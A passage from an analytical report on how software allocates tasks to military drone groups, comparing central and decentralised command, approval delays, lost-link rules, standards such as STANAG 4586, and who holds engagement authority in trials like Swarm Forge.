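| The plan needs more battery than a drone has | Catches it | Unlikely to help |
| The translation dropped the boundary | Misses it, unless software also compares the record with the order | Catches it if the operator notices that the line is absent |
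| The watch is on the wrong bridge | Misses it, since both bridges are permitted | Should catch it |
| The commander forgot to mention the village | Misses it | Helps only if the operator knows about the village |

The rule check is best at catching errors in arithmetic and geometry, which people are bad at checking in a hurry, while the readback is best at catching errors in meaning. A system with only one of them would leave one kind of error uncovered.

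Rules also cause problems when something happens that their designers did not expect. If a drone's battery fails in mid-flight and the only dry ground within reach is south of the river, a strict veto would force it down in the water. *GURU* acknowledges that symbolic systems are brittle in this way. Designers can write exceptions, but they have to think of each one beforehand, and each adds a line to the readback.

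A fair comparison would give both kinds of planner the same few hundred orders, some with deliberate gaps and contradictions. Researchers would then count the plans that broke a constraint and the orders the software wrongly refused. The second count matters because a planner that rejected every order would never break a constraint.

### Standards for tasks and status

The headquarters, the control station and the drones may come from different makers, so they need a common format for tasks and reports. Three standards provide much of this format in NATO and the US Air Force, and they differ in how much they can express about authority.

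STANAG 4586 is a NATO agreement that lets one country's control station work with another country's drone. Each type of drone has a software module that converts the common messages into its own commands. The standard defines five levels of interoperability:

| Level | What a control station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's images and data through another station |
| 2 | Receive them directly from the drone |
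| 3 | Also control the camera or other payload |
| 4 | Also fly the drone, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Also launch and recover it |

These levels describe which station controls which part of a drone. They are unrelated to the levels of automation described earlier. A level 4 station might have a pilot with a joystick or an allocator that acts without approval.

Splitting control like this can also interrupt a task unintentionally. Suppose a brigade has level 3 control of drone 1 and turns its camera away from the bridge towards a road. The allocator may still record the bridge watch as running because the drone is in the right place at the right time. The software has to check both the drone's position and where its camera is pointing against the task.

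The reserve is another weak point, because "keep one drone in reserve" is a rule about the whole group and the levels cover one drone at a time. The rule therefore exists only in the first station's software. If a second station takes control of drone 4, its operators will not know that drone 4 was the reserve unless somebody tells them separately.

The Universal Command and Control Interface, a US Air Force standard, works closer to the mission level. It defines messages that describe what a system can do, the tasks and plans it receives, and the progress of each task. A headquarters could send "watch the bridge from 6 p.m. to 9.05 p.m." as a task and get back an acceptance, a refusal or a progress report. The messages can also carry requests for control or approval and the replies.

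But a message format cannot make the receiving program wait for that reply. A valid approval also does not prove that a person read the plan, because the sending station may approve everything automatically. The buyer has to test this separately, for example by withholding the approval and checking that the drones stay where they are.

The Air Force's government reference architecture for autonomy divides the software into parts with agreed interfaces, so one company can build an aircraft and its flight software while another supplies the software that plans the mission. The Air Force uses this architecture for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters.

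If the mission software and the flight software are separate, designers can put an approval step or a boundary check at the connection between them, where it will keep working after somebody replaces the planner. The armed force still has to decide which actions should stop there.

| Standard | What it can express about authority | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| STANAG 4586 | Which station controls the drone or its payload | Whether a person or software decides at that station, and rules for the whole group |
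| Universal Command and Control Interface | Who sent a task, whether the receiver accepted it, and requests for approval with their replies | Whether the receiver obeys, and whether a person gave the approval |
| Reference architecture for autonomy | Which part of the software does which job, and where a check can go | Which actions need a check, and who carries it out |

None of these standards settles what a commander means by "dusk". An end time of 9.05 p.m. can pass unchanged from one maker's system to another's even if the commander meant 8.30. Sending the original sentence with the task would let people further down the chain compare the two.

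### What has to travel upwards

The last phrase of the order was "report vehicles". If headquarters hears nothing for an hour, that could mean that no vehicle crossed, that the recognition software missed the ones that did, or that the drone crashed at 6.10. Headquarters cannot tell these cases apart if the drone sends messages only when it detects something, so the drone also needs to send a regular signal that it is still watching.

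At least four kinds of information have to go up:

| Report | Example at the bridge | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A camera has covered the bridge without a break since 6 p.m. | Headquarters takes silence for an empty bridge |
| Change of plan | Drone 2 has failed and the reserve has replaced it | Headquarters promises the reserve to another unit |
| Refused task | With a thermal drone in reserve, nobody watches from 9.00 to 9.05 | Headquarters assumes full coverage |
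| Uncertainty | One vehicle, probably a truck, in poor light | A guess turns into a fact on the commander's map |

A refusal that includes its reason is far more useful to the commander than "impossible" alone. If the reply is "five minutes short, unless the reserve can be an ordinary drone," the commander can decide in a few seconds whether to accept an ordinary drone as the reserve.

Headquarters mainly needs to hear about changes of plan that affect something it is relying on, such as the coverage, the end time or the reserve. Such changes may also need permission from above. If drones 1 and 2 merely swap places in the schedule, the operator may want to see it, but the commander still gets the same pictures. The readback should include the rule for which changes are important enough to report, because otherwise the operator finds out what headquarters never received only after something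 has gone wrong.

Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* shows how easily a report can leave out the main point. In a fictional scene linked to the orchestrator challenge, three underwater vehicles are guarding a site when one of them, Bravo-1, goes silent. Another reports that Bravo-1 has engaged an intruder and that the other two vehicles are undamaged. The watch officer tells them to continue surveillance. The report doesn't give Bravo-1's condition, so the officer has to guess whether it is lost, damaged or only out of contact. A fixed form with one line per vehicle would have made the omission obvious.

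Uncertainty is the hardest of the four to report well. In *Neurosymbolic planning using natural language communication for cooperative autonomous vehicles*, Bhatt and Li describe a possible method, though for cars. Each car regularly broadcasts its position and direction in a few bytes. Cars likely to affect one another then exchange short plain-language descriptions, such as a motorcycle approaching fast from the left, each with a confidence value. The receiving car gives more weight to messages that reduce its uncertainty about the scene. The team evaluated the method in a driving simulator.

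The confidence values come from a method called conformal prediction. Developers run the model on examples with known answers, compare its confidence scores with its actual errors, and use the comparison to set how much confidence it can report in new cases. The values are reliable as long as the new cases resemble the examples. Cars at one junction are fairly similar to cars at another, but an enemy who covers trucks with branches is trying to produce cases that the developers never saw. A report from the bridge should therefore include the image as well as the confidence value.

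Short text messages suit drones with weak radio links because a sentence takes far less capacity than video. But they make it easier to count the same observation twice. If drones 1 and 5 both report a truck during a handover, headquarters may add two trucks to its map, or treat the second report as confirmation of the first. In one account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, three Patriot units reinforced one another's mistake in much the same way. Each message needs to include the time, place and sensor of the observation, and a summary that merges messages has to keep those details.

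Such summaries are necessary because the drones send so many messages. If each of the six drones sends its status every ten seconds, the group produces 2,160 messages an hour, and a brigade with ten such groups receives 21,600, which software has to reduce to a few lines. *UAV-SwarmAgent* has the same problem on a smaller scale, with dozens of frames per mission, and suggests ranking the reports by score and combining neighbouring frames into one.

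That works for finding a burning house, where the operator needs one good image. At the bridge, a summary that combined neighbouring frames could reduce a column of eight trucks to a single report of "vehicles". The commander would need a count, which the phrase "report vehicles" does not specify.

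## How tightly allocation should be tied to higher command

A headquarters that can send tasks to the drones and receive their reports can also make the drones wait for permission. In the valley, the brigade might require approval only for changes to the radio relay, or for every new plan. Tighter control lets the brigade apply its wider knowledge, but it also makes the drones depend on a radio link and a busy staff officer. Armed forces argued about this choice long before they had drones, and their doctrines for soldiers and crewed aircraft are the usual starting point. How the drones coordinate with one another also matters.

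### Four ways to coordinate a group

Scharre's *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014) argues that the militaries that benefit most from swarms will be those that also work out the doctrine, training and command structures for them. Scharre's later article, *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), describes four ways to coordinate a group, from most to least centralised. The last column of the table follows from the other two columns.

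| Model | How the drones coordinate | Links they need | What higher command has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | One planner collects data from every drone and gives each its task | High bandwidth to the planner | Goals and limits. It can also change any single task |
| Hierarchical | Squad controllers each direct a few drones and take orders from a controller above them | High bandwidth up the chain | Tasks and limits for each squad |
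| Consensus | The drones vote or hold auctions | Low bandwidth between drones | A list of tasks with priorities, at the start or at intervals |
| Emergent | Each drone reacts to what it observes the others doing, like a bird in a flock | No direct link | Goals and rules of behaviour before take-off |

Suppose one of the drones watching the north crossing fails. A central planner computes a new plan and sends it to the other five. In a hierarchy, the squad controller at the crossing rearranges its own drones and asks for help only if it has too few. With consensus, the drones hold another auction. In an emergent group, the neighbouring drones move into the gap, and headquarters may never learn about it.

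A group can use a central planner without being tightly connected to higher command. The planner could run all night on the operator's laptop without needing anything from the brigade. Conversely, six drones that allocate tasks by auction might have to wait for a colonel's approval before acting on the result. The four models describe only coordination inside the group, so a commander still has to decide which results need approval.

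One mission can also combine several models. Scharre gives the example of strategy-game software, in which some programs coordinate the members of a squad, others direct several squads, and another decides when to attack. Mendes Pedro and Schulte (2025), in *Optimization-Based Automated Tasking for Complex Multi-Drone Missions*, choose the model according to the task. In their design for helicopter crews, a central planner handles a coordinated attack because this requires relatively little calculation. They propose distributed planning for reconnaissance because working out good search routes for every drone at once could take too long.

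Scharre's criteria for choosing include how much the commander knows beforehand, how fast the situation changes, how closely the drones have to cooperate, how reliable the links are and how bad a failure would be. These can favour different methods for the same mission. In the valley, the drones depend heavily on one relay, which favours central planning, but the hills make the links unreliable, which favours consensus. Scharre proposes a group that uses bandwidth when it is available and falls back on decentralised decisions when it isn't.

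### Mission command and the air tasking cycle

Under mission command, a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. According to CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?*, an analysis of how to command uncrewed jets, the idea goes back to the nineteenth century and formally entered American military writing in 1905. In 1962 it led to a version for air power, centralised command and decentralised execution. The US Air Force now adds "distributed control" between the two. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, explains that Australian doctrine uses the same three parts and makes them depend on a shared understanding of the commander's intent.

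Air forces centralise more than armies do, partly because they have few aircraft and many units that want them. The air tasking cycle is how staffs divide them up. It has six stages, which the table compares with the valley mission:

| Stage | What the staff produce | Equivalent in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | A recommended division of the air effort between objectives | Find out by dawn which crossing is clear |
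| 2. Target development | A ranked list that the joint commander approves | The two crossings and the road, in order of importance |
| 3. Weaponeering and allocation | The number of flights by each type of aircraft for each task | Six drones, two of them with thermal cameras |
| 4. Production of the order | A daily air tasking order with special instructions | The group's airspace and hours |
| 5. Execution | The flights, with any changes the air commander makes | Assignment, schedule, routes and replanning |
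| 6. Assessment | A continuous judgement of results, which feeds into the other stages | Reports on vehicles and gaps in coverage |

(Air forces use "allocation" for the third stage, where staff decide how many flights each task gets. An allocator's main work, choosing a drone for each task, mostly falls in the fifth.)

A daily order cannot specify which drone watches which crossing if that changes every few minutes, but it can set the goal, the number of drones, the airspace and the hours. That would be a fairly natural way to apply the air force doctrine to a drone group. The first three of the eight decisions would be made centrally, and the operator and the allocator would make the next three.

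CSIS describes the choice as a trade-off between responding quickly to events and concentrating aircraft where the whole operation needs them. It recommends that uncrewed jets answer to a nearby pilot when a mission needs rapid adjustments, and to a command centre when it needs mass and unity of effort. It also wants mission command built into the algorithms. That would be difficult for the allocators described so far, because someone must first turn the commander's intent into tasks for them.

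### The case for a tight connection

Each group can have the best possible plan while the force as a whole has a poor one. Suppose the valley operator has two thermal drones, and the second adds 4 points to the valley's plan. A neighbouring unit has no thermal drone, and one would add 9 points there. The valley's allocator will keep both drones because it does not have the neighbour's scores. A headquarters with both sets of scores could move one drone and gain 5 points overall. Such transfers would be worth making more often when drones are scarcer.

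Conflicts over airspace are more dangerous than poor use of drones. A route that is safe for one group of drones may cross the path of a helicopter or artillery shells, and neither unit can see the problem in its own plan. Ten units checking their plans directly with one another would have 45 pairs to check, but only ten connections are needed if each sends its plan to one headquarters. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that large numbers of drones need software that builds a common picture, keeps aircraft apart, assigns tasks and tracks each drone's owner and location.

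Higher command may also know about events far outside the group's area. In an example from CSIS, crewed fighters and uncrewed jets are searching for enemy aircraft when the command post learns that other enemy fighters are about to attack a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The command post sends the uncrewed jets to protect it, and the crewed fighters continue their search at greater risk. An allocator on board the uncrewed jets could not have produced this plan without the command post's information.

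History gives some support to central direction, though a single commander has not always been enough. CSIS notes that one commander oversaw all American aircraft at the Battle of Midway, but land-based and sea-based aircraft still failed to work together properly. In Korea, each service had its own command structure, and rivalry and poor communication continued. By the 1991 Gulf War, the Americans had a single air component commander and a common tasking order, which CSIS credits with much better coordination.

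The remaining argument is about accountability. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, point out that clear central authority makes it easier to assign responsibility and audit decisions. They also expect central software to be more predictable, since engineers can make it give the same output for the same input. This would help an investigator reconstruct why a drone left its post. But accountability does not require headquarters to approve every change. A commander who delegates a decision in writing remains responsible for it, and an officer who approves hundreds of plans an hour may be accountable only in a formal sense.

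Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, both at the German Aerospace Center, go further and conclude that central control with backup command nodes and mesh networks outperforms the alternatives on every measure. Their own ratings don't show this:

| Measure | Central | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | High | Medium | High |
| Fault tolerance | Medium, with backups | High | High |
| Predictability | High | Low | Medium |
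| Ease of human involvement | High | Low | Low |
| Adaptability | High | Low | High |
| Robust communication | Medium, with backups | High | High |

Central control rates lower on fault tolerance and communication, even with the backups. The ratings also summarize trends in other studies and don't come from an experiment. It is easier to accept the paper's more cautious claim that the choice between central and hybrid control is a trade-off between human oversight and resistance to faults and lost links.

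The same paper cites research in which groups of mixed vehicles finished missions 40% faster and covered 60% more area than groups of identical ones. These results support mixing vehicles, but they don't show that a central planner should direct them. A planner with information about what every vehicle can do does have an obvious advantage in matching vehicles to tasks.

### The case for a loose connection

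Tying allocation tightly to higher command requires communication links that will be among an enemy's first targets. Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, treat jamming as an integral part of warfare and conclude that nobody can guarantee a permanent link to a distant command station. If every new plan in the valley needs approval from brigade, jamming the link to brigade stops all replanning, even though the drones can still fly, use their cameras and communicate with one another.

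A central node is also a single point of failure, and backups protect against only some causes of failure. If a command node is down 5% of the time, two independent nodes are both down only 0.25% of the time. But if both depend on frequencies that the enemy is jamming, they fail together and the second adds almost no protection. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich also recommend delegating decisions and letting each drone act independently within broad limits. Both measures loosen the tie to higher command, so their position is closer to the decentralisers' than their conclusion suggests.

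Even with a perfect link, the person approving requests has limited time. If ten groups each ask the brigade for approval once a minute, and each review takes 15 seconds, the brigade has 150 seconds of work every minute. Two officers could not keep up, and it would take four to keep each officer below the 70% limit on utilisation. The brigade could automate the approvals, but then the drones would be waiting for a second computer to decide, rather than a person.

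Commanders with a good view of the drones may also interfere in details that others could handle better. A general who moves one drone to get a better picture, for example, may leave a gap that the others have to fill. The US Army's 1986 field manual, which CSIS quotes, warned that "over centralization slows action and leads to inertia". Heilemann and colleagues cite research by Coppin and Legras in which a swarm's performance fell sharply when people intervened directly in its algorithms.

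Scharre adds that decentralised forces are hard to defeat. When American and British paratroopers landed scattered across Normandy in 1944, the Allied plan broke down, but the Germans found the many small groups almost impossible to counter. The comparison has limits, because the paratroopers were trained people who could recognise a farmer or a medic, whereas Scharre's example of simple guidance, which includes "shoot anyone not dressed like you", would be a terrible rule for software.

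Units can have the wider picture without having to ask higher command for permission to act. According to the Small Wars Journal (2026), Ukraine's Delta system combines drone video, electronic warfare data and intelligence from allies in one operational picture, and developers built it from the bottom up to meet the demands of frontline units. An operator could use such a picture to avoid another unit's drones without waiting for approval. Sharing the picture therefore answers much of the case for tying allocation tightly to higher command when the link works, but it does not settle which unit gets the only spare thermal drone when two units want it.

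### What a delay in approval costs

A simple model gives some idea of when waiting for approval is worthwhile. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real force. Let m be the average time between a new plan taking effect and the next event that upsets it, and d the time it takes to get a replacement approved. The plan is then good for m seconds and out of date for d seconds, over and over:

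Share of time out of date = d / (m + d)

If events make a plan out of date after 60 seconds on average and approving a new one takes 45 seconds, the current plan is out of date 45 / 105 = 43% of the time. If approval takes 5 seconds, it is out of date 5 / 65 = 8% of the time.

The model assumes that:

- software detects each event and proposes a new plan immediately
- headquarters approves every proposal, and the link never fails
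- the drones follow the old plan while they wait
- any event makes the whole plan out of date
- nothing else goes wrong during the wait

The last assumption flatters the slow case. If events keep arriving at random during the wait, an approved plan may already be out of date when it takes effect. Suppose the software sends a new proposal after every event, and each one takes d seconds to approve. The plan in force is then current only if nothing has happened in the last d seconds, so the share of time out of date becomes:

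1 − e^(−d/m)

That gives 53% for a 45-second delay and 8% for a 5-second delay. But assuming that any event spoils the whole plan overstates the effect of delay. If one drone fails and the other five still have sensible tasks, most of the old plan remains useful.

A current plan can also be a bad one. Suppose a plan from headquarters is always good while it is current, but some plans that the operator approves in 5 seconds are bad because the operator lacks the wider picture. If a bad plan costs as much as an outdated one, the first formula gives the share of bad local plans at which both arrangements do equally well:

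| Average time before an event upsets the plan | Out of date, 45-second approval | Out of date, 5-second approval | Share of local plans that must be bad before waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 43% | 8% | 38% |
| 10 minutes | 7% | 1% | 6% |
| 1 hour | 1.2% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

When something happens every minute, waiting for headquarters is worthwhile only if the operator's plans would be bad more than a third of the time. On a quiet patrol with one change an hour, the wait is justified even if headquarters knows only slightly more than the operator. This suggests that a commander should loosen headquarters' control over allocation as events speed up during a mission, although that may also be when the commander most wants to intervene.

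A bad plan can also do far more harm than an outdated one. If a drone in the wrong airspace could hit a helicopter, checking the plan is worth a few extra seconds of poor camera coverage. It therefore makes sense to send only certain changes to the brigade for approval. If one change in five needs the 45-second approval and the operator handles the rest in 5 seconds, the average delay is 13 seconds, and the plan is out of date 18% of the time instead of 43%. The brigade would still check every change to the relay or the airspace.

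### Authority granted in advance

If contact fails completely, the drones need some other basis for acting. Visser uses the term "delegated autonomy" for software that follows set directions and rules when it receives no input. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich call a similar arrangement "anticipatory supervision", because people set the limits before the software starts to make decisions. They consider it possible even in a decentralised group, where they think close supervision in real time is impractical.

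A grant of authority for the valley might look like this:

| Limit | What the drones may do without contact | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Fly inside the valley, below an agreed height | Follow a vehicle out of the valley |
| Time | Continue until 5.35 a.m. | Stay longer because the task is unfinished |
| Task | Watch the crossings and the road, swap assignments, replace a failed drone | Take on new kinds of task or use a weapon |

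These limits also help the rest of the force. If headquarters knows that the drones will stay inside the valley until 5.35, it can send other aircraft around them without hearing from the group. But the valley's airspace stays closed until then. If contact fails at 4.50, a helicopter that needs to cross at 5.10 cannot do so. A grant that ended at 5.05 would let it through, but it would also end the watch half an hour earlier.

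A fixed time is safer than "45 minutes after losing contact". A link can fail in only one direction, so headquarters and the drones may register the loss at different times. If the drones receive nothing after 4.50 a.m. but headquarters keeps receiving pictures until 5 a.m., headquarters will expect the drones to stay ten minutes longer than they will.

The grant should also cover what happens when contact returns. By then the drones may have rearranged their tasks, and headquarters may have promised one of the drones to another unit. It seems sensible for the drones to report their current plan first and keep to it until the operator or headquarters changes it. If they accepted every order queued during the break, they might carry out instructions for a situation that had ended half an hour earlier.

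Advance authority works best when the commander can foresee the likely problems, though a human crew can also handle unforeseen ones. In one of Visser's hypothetical cases, two crewed jets lose most of their communications after receiving a task, and the pilots weigh fuel, threats and the risk to civilians before deciding whether to continue. A group of drones would have only the limits someone had written for it, and stopping may be the safest course if the situation no longer resembles what its commander expected.

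### Returning home

The simplest rule for a drone that loses contact is to fly back. This is predictable, saves the drones, and prevents them from acting for hours on old information, but it lets an enemy end the mission by jamming the link. In the valley, if the relay lost contact with the base and left, the drones beyond the hills could lose contact too and follow it back, even though their own radios still worked.

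The result depends heavily on how long a drone waits before it treats the link as lost. Suppose each drone loses its link six times an hour, and the breaks are exponentially distributed with an average length of 20 seconds. With a 30-second limit, 22% of the breaks would trigger a return, or about 1.3 returns per drone every hour. With a two-minute limit, a drone would turn back only about once in 67 hours, but one that really had lost contact would fly for two minutes before responding.

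A return rule can be combined with advance authority. The camera drones could finish their watch within the limits of that authority and then return, while the relay stays until the others have passed it. An immediate return might be better for a drone near an airport or a border. A single setting for the whole group would be easier to explain to an operator, but it would not account for how the relay's departure affects the other drones.

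### A commander in a nearby aircraft

Manned-unmanned teaming puts a person close to the drones, usually in a crewed aircraft that flies the same mission. Heilemann and colleagues give two reasons for this: a short link is harder to jam than one to a distant station, and ethical guidelines require a human with authority on site. The pilot may still lose contact with headquarters and so also needs authority in advance, but can interpret the commander's intent when the written limits do not fit the situation.

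Heilemann and colleagues tested this arrangement in a fighter simulator with eight experienced German Air Force pilots. Each pilot directed three uncrewed combat aircraft in four missions. In two missions, the pilot placed every task in the plan by hand. In the other two, a central planning program, located with the pilot, adjusted the plan around each new task and could also choose the vehicle if the pilot wanted.

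| Result | By hand | With the central planner |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to delegate a task | 0.9 seconds longer | 0.9 seconds shorter |
| Planning errors in all missions | 3 | 2 |
| Average time to find and correct an error | About 180 seconds | About 20 seconds |

The 0.9-second difference excludes delegations that took more than 20 seconds. Most of those were done by hand and involved interdependent tasks, so the planner's real advantage was probably larger. The times for correcting errors are based on only five errors, so they may be less impressive than they look.

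Pilots could also order a team task, which the planner split up and shared among the aircraft. They did so in 81% of the situations that called for teamwork, and it saved an average of 9.5 seconds. Of the 105 smaller tasks the planner distributed, the pilots moved only nine. In all nine cases, the planner had given the task to the pilot's own aircraft and the pilot did not want to do it. Heilemann and colleagues take this as evidence that pilots can spot the planner's wrong decisions. But the pilots may equally have noticed that the plan gave them more work, which is little evidence that they would notice a mistake in another aircraft's task.

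The pilots then flew six full missions with different mixtures of single aircraft and swarms. They completed every mission, none felt overwhelmed, and directing the same mission took about as much effort with a swarm as without one. A program translated each order to the swarm into settings for all its members, so the pilot never had to steer them separately. This is the most relevant experiment here on central control of a mixed group, and it suggests that one nearby person with a central planner can manage such a group when everything works.

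Everything largely worked in the experiment by Heilemann and colleagues, and they recommend that later experiments include failures of the planner and the aircraft. They also found that delegation may take too long when time is critical. Because a pilot commanded from the cockpit in every condition, the experiment cannot show whether a pilot does better than a command centre, with or without jamming. A fair test would give both the same mission and then interrupt the communication links.

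The same paper describes earlier simulator experiments that provide evidence against giving the drones too much independence. When up to five uncrewed aircraft negotiated the parts of a complex task among themselves, pilots had less awareness of the situation and less control, and some became complacent. In another design, the aircraft pursued the mission on their own initiative alongside the pilot, who found their behaviour hard to follow. These results support having a central planner close to the pilot, but they don't show that the planner should answer to a distant headquarters.

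A distant headquarters may not need constant contact to be useful. In Ponda and colleagues' experiment with a mixed group, placing each new task once worked almost as well as directing the group continuously.

Helicopter crews may have less attention to spare than the pilots in this simulator, where the autopilot flew over 70% of the time. In Mendes Pedro and Schulte's design, the pilot picks a task from a short menu, the software proposes a plan, and the pilot approves it or asks for another. The pilot can also keep some drones out of the plan as a reserve. German Army pilots are due to test the design, but there are no results yet.

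### Errors that come from above

All of this assumes that higher command knows more than the group, but its information is sometimes wrong. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is a grave recent example. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the strike killed about 120 children during a campaign in which Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press accounts that cite US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

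The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so the causes remain uncertain. Maven is a targeting system, not a drone allocator, and these accounts contain no evidence that the wrong drone was assigned. The case is still relevant because an allocator takes its list of tasks as given and would inherit the same kind of error. If an entry is years out of date, even the best possible allocation will send a drone to the wrong place.

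A tight connection can make such errors larger without making them more frequent. Suppose any map has a 2% chance of showing a certain building wrongly. If ten groups share the brigade's map, there is a 2% chance that all ten have the building wrong. If each group has its own map and the errors are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one map is wrong, but practically no chance that all ten are. The average number of groups with a wrong map is the same in both cases, but separate maps make it possible to detect one group's error by comparing its map with the other nine.

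A loose connection has the opposite weakness. If the brigade discovers that a supposed depot has become a clinic, it can correct a shared map in seconds, but a group without contact will go on using the old one. Armed forces could reduce both problems by attaching a date and source to every map entry and requiring a fresh observation when an entry is too old. The operator also needs a way to send corrections upwards. If a drone's camera shows an ambulance outside the "depot", the operator should be able to report it, and the report should pause the task until someone has checked the map again, even if the task came from a higher authority.

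### What the Autonomous Warfare Command would settle

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Reuters' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) describes its purpose as building and providing autonomous and robotic capabilities for the whole US military, although its name suggests a headquarters that will direct drones in war. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will have "service-like authorities", meaning powers similar to those of the Army or the Navy. The command still needs legislation, and the Pentagon's target date is 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is to prepare for it.

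Autonomy Global's *A Drone Combatant Command* explains that in the American system, the services organise, train and equip forces, while operational orders run from the President through the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commanders. Each combatant commander is responsible for a region or a function. If the new command mainly provides drones, regional commanders will still decide what the drones do in their regions, and their subordinates will still have to decide how many changes need approval.

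An earlier proposal in Congress had a similar purpose. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a bill that would permit, but not require, the creation of a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. An official told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*) that one question was how to generate such forces and deliver them coherently to combatant commanders. The magazine reports that the committee debated at length whether a combatant command was the right form.

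The new national command could have a larger role, since Hegseth promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", and a command that combines the two might operate some drones itself. Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, already has its own autonomous warfare command. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2026) that this command will "employ" autonomous and uncrewed platforms. If the national command supplied drones to the regional one, both would have an interest in how the drones were used.

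The Autonomy Global article, an opinion piece, objects that drones are tools and that another headquarters would add bureaucracy where the armed forces need clearer authorities. It seems right that a new supplier of drones would not by itself clarify who has the authority to assign tasks, but the article may underestimate how much a supplier can influence that authority in practice. In May, when the plan was for a smaller command, Inside Government Contracts (2026) expected it to provide a lasting home for requirements and operational doctrine. If such a command buys software that requires brigade approval by default, many units will probably leave the setting as it is, and the purchase will have tied allocation more tightly to higher command across the whole force.

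Funding and overlapping offices could still change the plan. Defense One's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (2026) names two possible obstacles in its title. In May, Inside Government Contracts had already warned that nearly all the new money proposed for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group depended on a budget bill with an uncertain future. Williams's *Under new management* (2026) reports that in July Hegseth also ordered a separate manager for the Pentagon's portfolio of unmanned systems. Whichever office buys the drones could usefully require every allocator to let a commander set, for each kind of decision, whether the group must ask first, may act and report, or may act alone when contact fails.

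## Who decides on the use of force when software assigns tasks

A commander may let six drones swap camera posts without asking but still want a person to decide before any of them uses a weapon. The right to decide whether a weapon is used is called engagement authority. Armed forces and manufacturers usually promise to leave it with people. Lorenz Meier, chief executive of the drone-software company Auterion, said that software handles most of the workload "while humans make the decisions", according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion conducts first multi-manufacturer hybrid drone swarm strike demonstration*. But an attack by a group of drones involves at least four separate acts, and such a promise may hold for only one of them.

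### Four acts in one attack

Suppose the drones in the valley carried weapons, and a camera showed a vehicle at the north crossing. Somebody or something would have to settle four questions:

| Act | Question | A possible answer in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the target | What is it? | An army truck, not a tractor or an ambulance |
| Authorising the attack | Do the law and current orders permit an attack on it? | Yes, before 4.15 a.m. and while the road is empty |
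| Choosing the drone | Which drone carries it out, and when? | Drone 3, in two minutes |
| Confirming at the moment of use | Is all of this still true? | The truck is still there and the road is still empty |

Choosing the drone is ordinary task allocation. Identification is a question of fact, while authorisation also requires legal and military judgement, because whoever gives it must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. A person who flies one drone by hand does all four steps almost without noticing, since they are still looking at the target when the drone arrives. In a group, a different person or program can do each step, and confirmation is the easiest to omit because the attack can go ahead without it.

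Software can also identify targets without having the authority to attack them. In June 2026, drones on Salisbury Plain in England picked out targets in woodland after swarming software had divided up the area, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). A person who authorised attacks from the resulting list would still depend on the software to identify the targets.

### The Swarm Forge trial

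On 8 January 2026, American troops at Camp Blanding in Florida launched four small drones towards a column of inflatable tanks. One drone led the other three, which hit their targets at almost the same time. The trial was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project to test ways of fighting with and against AI.

The published accounts differ on who decided what. In DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), an official said that a single operator "commanded" three different types of drone, but did not say whether or how the trial used AI. Breaking Defense quotes the narrator of the Pentagon's video as saying that "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the group, told the same outlet that the operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Auterion's announcement (2026) adds that the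 operator authorised "lethal effects", while software handled navigation, formation and final guidance and kept the drones out of one another's way.

| Act | Pentagon video | Auterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the target | The leader drone | The operator |
| Authorising the attack | No information | The operator |
| Choosing the drone | No information | Apparently the software, as one of the details |
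| Confirming at the moment of use | No information | No information |

The two versions may be compatible. The leader drone may have found the tanks and shown them to the operator, who then designated them, or the narrator may have been describing what the project hopes to achieve. Whether the operator designated the targets hardly mattered on a closed range with nothing else to hit, but it would be critical on a road that farmers also use.

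An earlier exercise in Hawaii shows more clearly what the same software leaves to the operator. *How Auterion's Nemyx Accelerated Swarming in Days at JPMRC* (Kirkendall, 2025), a company account, describes a simulated attack on four light vehicles. The operator found the vehicles and designated them on a screen, and the drones then flew to them and engaged them "without further operator input". The operator thus identified the targets and authorised the attack in a single step, and nobody confirmed anything afterwards. Soldiers with no piloting experience were flying such groups within two hours of training. That may be long enough to learn how to mark a vehicle, but it doesn't teach them to recognise civilian vehicles.

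Under the Pentagon's plans for the project, the software would do more. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026), the Pentagon invited companies to offer software agents that assign roles among the drones, with "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions that can include finding and attacking a target. It also asked for "minimal operator intervention" under "meaningful human command". Both are possible if people exercise their command mostly before the mission starts, in which case the wording of their orders matters a great deal.

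### Changes after authorisation

Suppose an operator authorises attacks on three army trucks, and the allocator assigns a drone to each but then changes the plan. How much of the authorisation still applies depends on what the operator relied on when giving it.

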